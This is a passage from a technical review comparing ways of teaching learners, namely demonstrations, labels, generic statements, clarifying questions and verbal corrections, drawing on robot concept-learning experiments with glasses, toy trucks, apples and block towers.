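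Hiding the features severely impaired teaching in words but not teaching by demonstration (interaction coefficient 0.34, *p* < 0.001). Teachers who could no longer write "pink" or "triangle" resorted to messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which described single objects in a layout that would not come up again. They wrote more than teachers who saw the features, but their learners understood less. Even for the simplest concepts, these pairs scored lower over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations. In principle, they could have done well by listing the value of every object, and one teacher did so in every round, but most people found this too laborious.

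Demonstrators did not need to know what the objects looked like to the learner. In 75% of demonstrations, they simply earned the highest possible score. The learner could see the features of whatever the demonstrator collected and had to work out the rule. With the intermediate concepts, demonstrators rated the game easy and their learners rated it hard, whereas teachers and learners who used words agreed about the difficulty.

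In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had already found the same pattern in an earlier version of the game. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how many points a circle or square gained or lost. The results below come from 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The highest possible score was 186.

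| How the player learned | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the values of objects visible | 168 | 27 |
| Words from a teacher who saw colours and shapes | 100 | 49 |
| Words from a teacher who saw only values | 59 | 39 |
| Demonstrations by a teacher who saw colours and shapes | 98 | 52 |
| Demonstrations by a teacher who saw only values | 105 | 35 |
| Alone, with only colours and shapes visible | 59 | 49 |

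Learners who received messages scored 41 points lower when their teachers could not see the colours and shapes, and on average did no better than people who had no teacher. Learners who watched demonstrations scored seven points higher when their teachers could not see these features, but that difference is probably due to chance.

When teachers did see the features, words and demonstrations led to almost equal scores, but people learned different things from them. The researchers used each player's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much that player valued each colour, shape and combination. Learners who had watched demonstrations valued circles in general more highly. Only those who had received messages from a teacher with the same view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles.

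Words can single out one combination of features, but only if both people can refer to those features. A demonstration still works when the teacher and learner perceive things differently, but it conveys the concept less precisely. The greater precision of words did not raise scores in this game, possibly because many teachers began by writing about the best objects and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then adding verbal corrections, though they did not test this combination.

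Some ways of teaching with examples are less robust than demonstrations. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had computer programs teach 480 people to sort items arranged on a grid. The program revealed the label of one item from each category, and the learner had to work out the rest. Learners generally did worse when their grid was arranged differently from the program's. An error-free program whose grid matched the learner's poorly (0.3 on the researchers' scale) taught about as well as one that got 40% of its labels wrong but had a much better match (0.8).

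The difference probably comes from what the learner has to do with the example. Collecting a valuable object is informative however the teacher sees it, but a single labelled item helps only if items that look similar to the teacher also look similar to the learner.

### What people bring to a conversation

The human learners in these experiments already knew what "wings", "pink" and "triangle" meant and how to interpret an incomplete explanation. The efficiency gains measured when people teach people therefore apply only to a machine with comparable prior knowledge.

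*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) showed how much knowledge people take for granted when they give ordinary instructions. The study used 400 puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Some participants saw the examples and wrote instructions, which others tried to follow without seeing the examples. For 88% of the puzzles, at least one set of instructions worked, but people who followed instructions produced the right grid only about half the time.

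The successful instructions used 642 different words, including loose expressions such as "bump into". Writers used about equal numbers of phrases to say what to look for, to describe the steps, and to give ways to check the result. A program with a small set of exact commands has no equivalent for much of this.

Words can have an advantage over demonstrations even without a shared human language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own signals. Demonstrations worked better on the easiest task, but the invented words worked better as the tasks became harder. Each pair needed 128,000 training games to develop its signals, which people in a chat do not need.

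In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played simple video games whose rules they had to discover. The median number of attempts they needed fell from 4 to 2.25 when they could read advice from an earlier human player. A program given the same messages improved from 2.5 attempts to 1.25.

The program considers possible sets of game rules, or theories, and judges each theory *T* by its experience *E* and the advice *L*:

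P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*).

The first factor on the right is the probability of what happened in the game if the theory is true. The second is the probability that someone who believed the theory would write that advice, which the program estimates with a language model. The third favours simple theories. If the advice is to avoid yellow, theories in which yellow objects kill the player become more probable, though experience can still overturn them.

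This program started with a lot of prior knowledge. Its designers had supplied a language for describing game rules, and its language model had learned from text how people give advice. When the same language model played without the rest of the program, it did not improve significantly with advice. That model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about newer models. But it shows that understanding the words was not enough for this learner, which also had to turn them into predictions about the game and plan its moves.

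Even the full program could not use everything that people wrote. It learned more from messages written by another copy of the program than from human messages, which often contained analogies such as "orange is like terminator" or general strategies. Wrong advice misled both people and programs. In one game, a person and a program that had both read a false warning about harmless green blocks never touched them in the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Avoiding the blocks kept them from the experience that would have corrected the warning.

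## Telling similar glasses apart: right-or-wrong feedback, labels and general statements compared

People in a teaching experiment bring knowledge that researchers cannot remove or fully measure. When the learner is a program, researchers can fix what it knows at the start and vary only what the teacher says. Park and colleagues did this with the restaurant robot that has to tell brandy glasses from burgundy glasses.

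In each lesson, a simulated teacher marks one glass in an image of a table and asks "What is this?" If the learner answers correctly, the lesson ends and its memory stays as it was. If it answers wrongly or is unsure, the teacher responds in one of three ways, depending on the version of the experiment:

- The teacher says only that the answer is wrong ("This is not a burgundy glass").
- The teacher also gives the label ("This is a brandy glass").
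- The teacher gives the label and then answers a question from the learner, "How are brandy glasses and burgundy glasses different?", with generic statements such as "Brandy glasses have short stems".

The learner asks this question only the first time it confuses a particular pair of types. Three types of glass make three pairs, so the teacher answers at most three such questions. With five types, the maximum is ten.

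### Stored pictures, stored rules and a way to combine them

The learner has a store of rules and a store of pictures, which holds examples and counterexamples of each concept. When the learner mistakes a brandy glass for a burgundy glass and the teacher gives the right label, it saves the picture as an example of a brandy glass and a counterexample of a burgundy glass. A small classifier for each concept compares new objects with these pictures and returns a probability. If the teacher uses a new word, the learner starts a new set of examples for it.

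The rule store contains generic statements in logical form, each with a note of whether the teacher said it or the learner inferred it. The learner combines the two stores by treating both what it sees and what it has heard as uncertain evidence. It considers every combination of facts that could be true of a glass, which logicians call a possible world, and gives each world a probability:

P(world) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the statements that hold in it).

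A statement with confidence *p* has weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. Adding these weights is the same as multiplying the odds, so the calculation is easy to do by hand.

Park and colleagues give an example in which the picture classifiers are almost undecided, returning 0.61 for "brandy glass" and 0.62 for "burgundy glass". The learner is 0.90 confident that the stem is short. The odds are therefore 0.61/0.39 = 1.56 for a brandy glass and 0.90/0.10 = 9 for a short stem. The learner also knows that brandy glasses have short stems, and it turns this sentence into two rules, each with a confidence of 0.95. A world breaks the first rule if a brandy glass in it lacks a short stem, and the second if a glass in it has a short stem but is not a brandy glass. Breaking a rule divides the world's weight by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

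| Brandy glass? | Short stem? | Weight from vision alone | Weight with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 14.08 | 14.08 |
| Yes | No | 1.56 | 0.08 |
| No | Yes | 9.00 | 0.47 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column adds up to 15.63, of which the two brandy-glass worlds make up 14.16. The probability of a brandy glass therefore rises from 0.61 to 0.91. The probability of a burgundy glass stays at 0.62 because no rule mentions burgundy glasses. If the stem had looked long (a confidence of 0.10 that it was short), the probability of a brandy glass would have fallen to 0.20.

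The second rule goes beyond what the teacher said. The learner is guessing at the best explanation for what it sees. If it later hears that another type of glass has a short stem, it accepts either type as an explanation.

### What an answer about differences implies

In this example, the learner becomes confident that the glass is a brandy glass without becoming any less confident that it is a burgundy glass, because nobody has told it that a glass cannot be both. The teacher never says "Burgundy glasses do not have short stems", because Park and colleagues assume that people usually describe things by the properties they have. But the learner asked for a difference, so it can infer this rule and add it.

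In the example, the inferred rule alone lowers the probability of a burgundy glass from 0.62 to 0.19 and leaves that of a brandy glass at 0.61. Applying the same arithmetic to both pieces of knowledge together gives about 0.83 for a brandy glass and 0.16 for a burgundy glass.

The learner can also infer that the two types are otherwise alike. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any other important differences they knew of. If the learner already knows that burgundy glasses have wide bowls, it concludes that brandy glasses do too.

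Later evidence can cancel only the inference that the types are otherwise alike, because a teacher who left out a difference can add it later without contradiction. Naming a property that both types share, however, would not have answered the question. The learner therefore keeps its rules about missing attributes, but periodically checks its "otherwise alike" rules against a record of earlier lessons and deletes any that have a counterexample.

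Park and colleagues show how such a rule can be wrong. In their example, the learner confuses a burgundy glass with a champagne coupe and hears that burgundy glasses have wide, tapered bowls. Later it confuses a burgundy glass with a bordeaux glass, and the teacher says that burgundy glasses have wide, round bowls and bordeaux glasses have elliptical ones. The learner infers that bordeaux bowls are not both wide and round. This does not contradict the earlier statement that burgundy bowls are wide and tapered, so the learner wrongly applies that statement to bordeaux glasses, whose bowls are tapered but not wide.

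Deleting a rule after one counterexample is stricter than how people treat generic statements. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example that a boy who does not play with trucks would disprove "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". The learner is more tolerant of exceptions to rules that the teacher stated, because a glass that violates such a rule becomes less probable but not impossible. Park and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of exceptions to future work.

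### At least six times fewer corrected mistakes

Park and colleagues tested the three kinds of feedback on 40 random sequences of lessons. They also compared three ways for a learner to interpret generic statements: using only what the teacher said, adding the inference that the other type lacks the attribute, or adding both inferences. The easier task had brandy glasses, burgundy glasses and champagne coupes. The harder one added bordeaux and martini glasses. A run ended after 30 mistakes in the easier task or 60 in the harder one.

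At regular intervals, the researchers gave the learner an exam on separate images. For every glass and every type, they asked "Is this an X?" and recorded the learner's confidence. They scored the answers by mean average precision. To calculate it for brandy glasses, one sorts all the exam's glasses by the learner's confidence that each is a brandy glass, then moves down the list, measuring what share of the glasses so far are brandy glasses. The final score is the average over all types. A perfect ordering scores 1. If the exam has equal numbers of each type, a random ordering scores about 0.33 with three types and 0.20 with five.

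| What the learner used | 3 types: 5 mistakes | 15 | 30 | 5 types: 10 mistakes | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" only | 0.372 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.345 | 0.355 |
| Labels | 0.371 | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.241 | 0.346 | 0.426 |
| Labels and generic statements | 0.719 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.551 | 0.558 | 0.582 |
| The same, plus "the other type lacks it" | 0.727 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.681 |
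| The same, plus "otherwise alike" | 0.744 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.574 | 0.649 | 0.681 |

Labels added surprisingly little to right-or-wrong feedback. After five mistakes, both learners were close to chance. The learner given labels did clearly better only at the end of the harder task, where hearing "wrong" leaves four other types to choose from, compared with two in the easier task.

The generic statements made a much larger difference. In the easier task, a learner that heard them scored higher after five mistakes than the label learner did after 30. In the harder task, it scored higher after 10 than the label learner did after 60. In both tasks, then, it needed at most a sixth as many mistakes to match the label learner's score. The exact ratio is unknown because the label learners never reached the scores that the learners given generic statements had at their first exam.

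Nearly all of this advantage appeared immediately. Between 5 and 30 mistakes in the easier task, the learner that took the statements literally improved by only 0.03, while the label learner improved by 0.16. This fits how the literal learner asks questions, because once it has asked about every pair, the teacher has no more rules to give it and further mistakes add only pictures.

This experiment counts each mistake that the teacher corrects as one sample. The count leaves out the glasses that the learner named correctly, which is reasonable because the learner learned nothing from them. It also leaves out the teacher's extra sentences, but there were few of these. A bigger advantage for the generic statements was that the simulated teacher always knew every difference between two types and never made an error. A human teacher, such as a waiter, may be able to tell two glasses apart without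 being able to say how they differ.

### Why the unstated half of the answer matters

Inferring that the other type lacks an attribute raised the score from 0.750 to 0.805 by the end of the easier task, and from 0.582 to 0.681 in the harder one. The teacher said the same things with or without this inference, so the improvement required no extra effort from the teacher.

The learners' mistakes explain the improvement. Without the inference, the learner mistook 91% of brandy glasses for burgundy glasses but only 30% of burgundy glasses for brandy glasses. In this experiment, both glasses have a wide, tapered, round bowl, and a brandy glass also has a short stem. A long stem is therefore evidence against a brandy glass, but every positive statement about burgundy glasses is also true of brandy glasses, so no number of such statements could help the learner reject a brandy glass. When the learner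 also inferred that burgundy glasses lack short stems, the error rates were 24% for brandy glasses and 19% for burgundy glasses.

The evidence that the "otherwise alike" inference helps is much weaker. Learners that used it had slightly higher scores early on, especially in the harder task, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely and the scores later converged. Park and colleagues say they would need larger experiments to establish a difference.

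### The cost of knowing what a stem is

Before the first lesson, the learner could already recognise stems and bowls with 98.11% accuracy and their attributes, such as "short" or "wide", with 86.12% accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on these tests. Park and colleagues taught it these concepts by showing it every example of a stem or bowl in their data set, along with randomly chosen counterexamples. They had previously trained parts of its vision system for 80,000 steps on batches of 64 from Visual Genome, and then for 2,000 steps on batches of 16 from their own tabletop images, without the special types of glass. The comparison of 5 mistakes with 30 doesn't count any of this earlier training, which adds up to more than five million presentations of training items, many of them repeats.

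All versions of the learner had this preparation, but only those that heard generic statements could make full use of it. The label learner compared a new glass with stored pictures and had no rules connecting a type of glass to its parts, so it could recognise a short stem but could not use this to decide whether the glass was a brandy glass.

The experiment therefore does not show how much of the saving came from the words and how much from thinking about glasses in terms of attributes. Park and colleagues did not test a label learner that looks for stems and bowls the labelled brandy glasses have in common. Such a learner might well have closed some of the gap. In the idealised problem with ten attributes, eleven well-chosen labels were enough to identify any concept exactly, though real attributes are harder to perceive and the teacher in the glasses experiment chose examples less carefully.

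The robot's mistakes in recognizing attributes also limit how much general statements can help. If it misjudges about one attribute in seven, it will sometimes choose the wrong glass even with a correct rule about stems.

### Teaching truck types to a learner that barely knows the parts

Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) addressed part of this objection in their follow-up, *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*. They replaced the glasses with toy trucks and varied how well the learner could recognise parts at the start. An ontology here is a list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. In his abstract for Edinburgh Robotics' *Pre-VIVA talk*, Park explains that a learning system usually starts with a complete ontology. It may have to learn what a ladder looks like, but it knows that ladders exist and that fire trucks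 must have them.

The truck learner knew only that trucks have a load and a cabin. It did not know which types of truck exist or which parts belong to each type, and its ability to recognise the parts was limited. The researchers controlled this ability by first teaching it the parts from labels in 20, 100 or 200 lessons, which gave it an average accuracy of 74.83%, 88.86% or 98.17%.

The learner then saw 120 trucks, one at a time, and named the type of each. The easier task had four types, and the load alone was enough to tell them apart. The harder task had five types, and some pairs differed only in the cabin. Colours, wheels and positions varied at random as distractions. Park and colleagues ran 30 such sequences and counted the mistakes in each.

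One learner received only the right label after a mistake. A second also received generic statements such as "Missile trucks have rocket launchers, and dump trucks have dumpers." A third received both and could also explain its answers. When the teacher asked why it had thought a truck was a dump truck, it could point at part of the truck and say, "Because I thought this is a dumper."

The explanation shows the teacher what to correct. If the part is not a dumper, the teacher says so, and the learner saves that part of the image as a counterexample. If it is a dumper, the learner's rule was not enough, so the teacher points out that container trucks have dumpers too and that the two types have different cabins. The program leaves out explanations such as "it looked like a dump truck" because they would give the teacher nothing specific to correct.

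In the easier task, the learner that gave explanations made the fewest mistakes, even when its initial accuracy on parts was only about 75%. The learner with general statements alone came second and the label learner last. All the differences were statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻⁶). So general statements can help a learner that has had only 20 lessons on parts and recognises them much less reliably than the one in the glasses experiment.

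On the harder task, however, with the same poor recognition of parts, the learner that received generic statements did worse than the one that received only labels. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of cabin look alike and come in different colours. A true rule about cabins misleads a learner that keeps misidentifying them. The learner can also add wrong examples to its memory, because when it names a truck correctly but without much confidence, it saves what it takes to be the relevant parts as new examples.

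Explanations let the teacher correct errors about parts, and the learner that used them did marginally better than the label learner. With initial accuracies of about 89% and 98%, generic statements helped again even without explanations. Adding explanations significantly reduced mistakes at the two lower levels of accuracy (*p* = 0.015 and 0.005) but not at the highest (*p* = 0.187), where few errors about parts remained.

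Park and colleagues thus quantified at least some of the learner's preparation. Twenty lessons on parts are a modest addition to a course of 120 trucks, but 200 are more than the whole course. If the restaurant wanted to teach only five types of truck, giving 200 lessons on parts would hardly be efficient unless it already needed a robot that recognised them. The researchers did not test whether a label learner would catch up if given as many extra lessons on whole trucks.

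The total number of mistakes does not measure everything the learning required. All three learners relied on DINOv2, a ready-made model that turns images into numerical features, and Segment Anything, which finds the outlines of objects. The total also does not measure how much the teacher had to say. Asking for a reason, listening to it and correcting it takes more effort than giving a label.

In Park and colleagues' 2026 truck-building experiment, the learner started without any concepts of truck parts, and the final score reflected much of its difficulty in learning the vocabulary. Failing to find a needed part counted as an error, as did using a wrong one. The 21 rules in the domain still helped, and the learner usually heard a rule only after breaking it.

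This time, the learner with rules made fewer errors because it could rule out unsuitable parts when it planned a truck, not because the rules improved its vision. All the versions that learned part names recognised parts about equally well. The version that stored corrections as single cases did no better, within the uncertainty of the results, than the one that learned only the names. The score leaves out some of the teaching. The researchers had taught the learner colours from a small set of examples before the main tasks, and full demonstrations by the teacher did not count as errors.

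## The robot that does not know "granny smith": combining questions with corrections

The learner in the glasses experiment could ask a question only after it made a mistake. SECURE, the robot that Rubavicius and colleagues built, can also ask before it acts, so it has to decide when a question is worth the user's effort.

The user tells the robot, "Put the two granny smith apples inside the basket." The robot can pick up and put down apples, but it has no concept of a granny smith. It finds objects with Grounding DINO, a ready-made detector that outlines whatever matches a description in words. The detector finds nothing for "granny smith", but outlines every apple on the table for "granny smith apple". *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) reports that the match scores for these apples lay between 0.4 and 0.7. The robot uses these scores as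 its starting probabilities, so it begins with little idea which apples are granny smiths. A newer detector might well recognise granny smiths, but the experiment only needs a word that this robot doesn't know.

### One answer, six labels

Suppose there are six apples on the table. The robot says "Show me the two granny smiths" and the user points at two of them. Those two are positive examples. "The two granny smiths" implies that there are no others, so the remaining four apples are negative examples. The robot gets six labels from one message and two pointing gestures, whereas a user who labelled the apples one at a time would need six messages and six gestures.

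The original instruction already narrowed the possibilities. Six apples can be divided into granny smiths and other apples in 2^6 = 64 ways, but only 15 of these have exactly two granny smiths. The robot can therefore rule out 49 possibilities before anyone points at an apple, and the answer to its question picks out one of the remaining 15.

To recognise granny smiths in later scenes, the robot stores each apple as a list of numbers that describes its appearance. It averages the positive examples into one typical granny smith and the negative examples into one typical non-example, and compares new apples with both. An apple counts as positive if its probability of being a granny smith is at least 0.646 and as negative if it is at most 0.354. The robot leaves out apples in between because it is unsure about them.

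The number of negative labels grows with the number of objects in view, while the user's effort stays the same. With ten apples, the same two gestures would give eight negative labels. In experiments on simulated blocks, Rubavičius found that this reasoning helped most when scenes contained many objects, when the robot did several tasks in each scene, and when instructions often used words such as "the two" or "every".

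### What "No" implies depends on the action

If the robot picks up the wrong apple, the user says, "No. This is a golden delicious." This correction gives the robot a positive example of a golden delicious and a negative example of a granny smith, because the user would have had no reason to object if the apple had been a granny smith.

The robot could not get this second label from the words alone because, as far as it knew, an apple might be both a golden delicious and a granny smith. Rubavičius points out that a robot ignoring the implication could carry on with its plan, since it would still believe it was holding the right object.

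What a correction implies depends on what the robot was doing. The table shows this for Rubavicius and colleagues' example instruction, "Move every cube in front of a cylinder".

| What the robot did | What the user says, pointing | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up an object | "No. This is a cylinder." | The object is not a cube |
| Put a cube in front of an object | "No. This is a sphere." | The object is not a cylinder |
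| Declared the task finished | "No. This is a cube." | This cube still has to move |

The meaning of a correction therefore depends on what the robot has just done. After the robot has declared the task finished, "No. This is a cube" means that it overlooked a cube. If the robot has just put something in front of the object, the same words mean that it mistook a cube for a cylinder.

If the robot knows that the user is objecting to its choice of apple, a bare "no" is enough to show that the apple is not a granny smith. The rest of the correction adds the label "golden delicious", which is useless for the current task but may help with a later one. The rest of the correction matters much more when the robot has wrongly declared the task finished, because from "no" alone the robot would know only that it had missed something.

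### Whether to ask or to try

Before it acts, SECURE compares asking each available question with attempting the task. It scores each choice by the learning and reward expected from it.

The amount it expects to learn depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If an apple has a probability of 0.5 of being a granny smith, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no matter. At a probability of 1/3 it is 0.92 bits, and at 0 or 1 it is zero. In general, for a probability *p*,

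H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

SECURE adds up the entropy of every pairing of an object with a word. The expected information gain of a choice is the current total minus the total the robot expects after the user's reply, averaged over the replies it considers possible.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and −1 for a failed attempt. If its best guess about the objects has a probability *P* of being right, the expected reward for trying is therefore 2*P* − 1. A question has a negative reward because it takes effort to answer. In the apple experiment, this reward is −0.2 for each object the user must point at plus −0.6 for each descriptive term the user must interpret. "Show me the two granny smiths" has a reward of −(2 × 0.2 + 0.6) = −1, the same as a failed attempt.

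The robot picks the choice with the highest value of

*Q* = θ₁ × (expected information gain) + θ₂ × (expected reward).

Rubavičius gives the weights as θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 1.5. The program computes entropy with natural logarithms, so one bit of entropy counts as 0.69 in this formula.

In another example with six apples, the robot knows that two are granny smiths but not which two. Each apple has a 1/3 probability of being one, so the total entropy is 6 × 0.92 = 5.5 bits. This is more than the 3.9 bits needed to choose among the 15 possible pairs, because the formula treats the apples as independent. The robot's best guess at the pair has a 1/15 probability of being right. The comparison below assumes that the robot takes every label from the user's reply as certain.

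| Choice | Information gain in bits | Expected reward | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Show me the two granny smiths" | 5.5 | −1.00 | −0.74 |
| Ask "Show me a granny smith" | 1.9 | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Try the task | 0.7, if the first pick is wrong | −0.87 | −1.21 |

The robot asks for both apples, which it would not do on expected reward alone, because that question has the lowest of the three. As the robot learns to recognise granny smiths, it has less to find out and its best guess becomes more reliable, so trying the task soon has a higher value than asking. SECURE's actual figures differ from these because it recalculates every probability with its picture classifier, whose estimates remain cautious after a few examples.

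A robot that ignores what "the two" implies would expect two positive examples from the first question but none of the four negative ones, so it would have less reason to accept the larger penalty for asking it. Rubavicius and colleagues note that such a robot expects to learn as much from "Show me a cube" as from "Show me the one cube".

### Sixty tasks with simulated blocks

Rubavicius and colleagues compared three versions of the robot, all of which learned from corrections while carrying out a task. The full system could also ask questions and work out what the answers implied. A literal version could ask questions but learned only from the objects the user pointed at. The third version could not ask questions.

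Each scene in the simulation contained six or seven blocks, and instructions had the form "move every red cube to the left of the one cylinder". At the start, the robot knew words such as "every" and "to the left of", but none of the 13 words for textures, shapes and colours. It worked through 60 episodes, each with a new task and up to five attempts. A simulated user answered its questions and corrected its mistakes. The researchers averaged the results over five runs. The penalty for asking questions was low here, at 0.1 for each object and each descriptive word.

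Both versions that could ask questions earned significantly more total reward than the version that relied on corrections. The full system was ahead of the literal version for most of the series, though the difference was not significant between tasks 33 and 37.

At the start of every task, the researchers tested how well each robot had grounded its words. They used the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the objects the robot picked out for a word that were correct and the proportion of all the correct objects that it picked out. The full system scored about 5 points higher on average than the literal version and about 10 points higher than the version without questions.

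The comparison with the literal version is a better test of logical consequences, because both robots could ask questions. But the full system rated some questions as more informative than the literal version did, so it asked different questions and received different answers. The 5-point difference therefore reflects both better questions and better use of the replies.

A variation on the experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from negative examples. The researchers gave some robots a false, optimistic initial belief that each of the three texture words probably applied to every block (a probability of 0.7), and others a false, pessimistic one that each probably applied to none (0.3). With the optimistic belief, the literal version's grounding fell to about the level of the version without questions, while the full system's hardly changed. With the pessimistic belief, the three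 versions showed no significant difference in grounding. A robot that already assumes most blocks are not dotted gains little from working out which ones are not.

The 60 episodes don't include some earlier training. The researchers had already trained the question-asking versions to balance information against reward, using reinforcement learning on other simulated tasks with five of the 13 words. The robots also relied on a pretrained vision model and on a language model that translated phrases such as "the one red cube" into logic.

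### Four tables of apples

For the physical experiment, the researchers set up four scenes, each with a basket, exactly two granny smiths and a varying selection of other apples. The instruction was always to put the two granny smiths in the basket. Each version of the robot went through the scenes in all 24 possible orders, starting each time without the concept. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

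| Version | Final reward | Total cost | Grounding score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 ± 0.53 | −7.70 ± 0.53 | 50.5 ± 3.7 |
| Questions, literal answers | −3.45 ± 0.72 | −7.45 ± 0.72 | 45.1 ± 3.1 |
| Full system | 0.47 ± 0.44 | −3.63 ± 0.44 | 51.6 ± 4.0 |

The final reward is the number of completed tasks minus a penalty for questions and mistakes. The difference between the first two columns is about 4 for all three versions, so each eventually completed nearly every task. The full system's total penalty was about half that of the other two.

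The corrections-only robot needed about three attempts per scene. In one example conversation, it picked up a golden delicious, a russet and a red delicious before it got the task right. The literal robot often asked "Show me a granny smith" first, but this showed it only one of the two apples, so it usually made several wrong picks afterwards. The full system asked to see both granny smiths and put them in the basket. In the example that Rubavicius and colleagues print, it then completed the next scene without any help, which was better than its typical performance. If it had needed one question in the first scene and no help afterwards, its final reward would have been 3 instead of 0.47, so on average it must have needed help in most scenes.

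The grounding scores leave it unclear how much the robot learned about granny smiths. The full system scored 51.6 and the corrections-only robot 50.5, a difference well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence here that adding questions to corrections produced a better concept. A robot that called all six apples in a scene granny smiths would score 50. The scores are averages that include the test before the first task, when the robot has had no lessons, so they understate what it knew by the end.

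The two results are compatible because when the robot asks "Show me the two granny smiths", the user points out the very apples it has to move. Like the demonstration in the hidden-sequence problem, the answer lets the robot complete the current task even if it learns nothing. Wrong picks hurt performance on the task, but each one shows the robot an apple it had confused with a granny smith, and such near misses are useful negative examples.

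How much effort the robot saves also depends on how the researchers weighted questions against corrections. They gave questions a higher weight than in the simulation so that the robot would ask only when it was very uncertain. With these weights, pointing out two apples counts as the same effort as correcting one mistake, which seems reasonable. If it counted as twice the effort and the robot kept asking as often, nearly all of the robot's advantage would disappear.

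### Full corrections against a bare "no"

All three versions of the apple robot heard complete corrections, so these experiments cannot show what the words added. Appelgren and Lascarides tested this directly in an earlier paper, *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (2019), using a program that stacks ten coloured blocks into a tower without knowing the rules for their order. When it breaks a rule, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." The program starts with no colour words and receives each block's colour only as three numbers.

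The teacher's sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that every red block must sit on a blue block, or that every blue block must have a red block on top. The program can work out which is right because a correction makes sense only if the last action broke the rule. Suppose it has just put block A on block B, and the teacher points at the tower:

- If red blocks must sit on blue ones, A is red and B is not blue.
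- If blue blocks must have red ones on top, A is not red and B is blue.

If the program can already recognise either colour, it can infer the rule and the missing label. Otherwise it asks, "Is the top block red?" Whether the teacher says yes or no, the program learns which rule applies and gets a label for each block, because the correction has already linked all three.

*Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) compared this program with a baseline that heard only "no" and saw where the teacher pointed. The baseline could infer that blocks like A must not go on blocks like B. When the teacher pointed at a block that no longer fitted anywhere, it tested possible rules by deliberately trying to break one. Another program avoided repeating a mistake within a task but learned nothing from one task to the next. The table shows the average number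 of corrected mistakes over 50 building tasks.

| Hidden rules | No learning between tasks | "No" and pointing | Full corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One about order, one limiting a colour | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two about order | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three about order | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Full corrections reduced the number of mistakes by a factor of 3.3 to 5.0. This is a fairly direct comparison of verbal corrections with right-or-wrong feedback, and the baseline also had pointing to help it. But the count leaves out the questions that the program with full corrections could ask and the baseline could not, so some of the reduction may come from the answers.

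The words help because they show which blocks belong together. The baseline cannot tell that two slightly different reds count as the same colour in a rule. In the simplest task of the 2019 experiments, which had one rule, it accumulated 25 separate rules about unnamed colours. Appelgren and Lascarides also found that the program with full corrections learned three rules faster when all mentioned red than when each involved different colours. Once it had grounded "red" for one rule, it could use the word in the others.

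If the teacher corrects every mistake immediately, silence means that an action was acceptable. When the program used this inference, its average number of mistakes in the task with three rules fell from 38.3 to 35.5. The improvement was larger, from 17.7 to 12.8, in the task where every red block had to be on a blue one and every blue block had to be under a red one.

Such inferences reduce mistakes but require more computation. With two rules that each limited a tower to three blocks of a given colour, the program made 11.7 mistakes if it drew a conclusion only about the block it had just placed. It made 7.7 if it also worked out which blocks further down must have the same colour. When Appelgren and Lascarides had it reason about the blocks left on the table as well, it had to consider about a million (2^20) combinations and ran out of memory. SECURE's calculations also grow with the number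 of objects and the length of the conversation. This was manageable with a few apples, but Rubavicius and colleagues expect larger scenes to require approximate methods.

### Teachers who make mistakes

SECURE's designers specified what a correction implies for picking up, putting down and declaring a task finished, so the system does not learn these implications itself. They would have to add new ones for an action such as moving to another room. They also limited the conversations to properties that stay the same, such as an apple's variety. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) extended the approach to corrections about how to do something, such as "no, do it gently".

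SECURE also assumes that the user is cooperative, accurate and prompt. This assumption matters more for SECURE than for a robot that collects labels one at a time, because SECURE infers several labels from one answer, so one mistake can produce several wrong labels. Suppose the user answers "Show me the two granny smiths" by pointing at one granny smith and one golden delicious. SECURE records the golden delicious as a positive example and the granny smith that the user missed as a negative one. A robot that took the answer literally would make only the first error.

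In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2021) tested the tower builder with a less reliable teacher. Some mistakes in that task are hard to spot because the tower looks fine but one of the remaining blocks no longer has anywhere to go. When the teacher overlooked some or all of these, but the corrections it did give were reliable, the program made more mistakes but still seemed to become about equally proficient by the end.

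Errors about the tower were much more harmful. The teacher failed to object to a block that broke a rule, or objected to an acceptable one, with a probability of 10% or 25% for each kind of error. The original program treats every correction as proof that its last action was wrong and every silence as proof that it was right. In a significant number of cases, it failed to learn the task and ended up acting almost at random.

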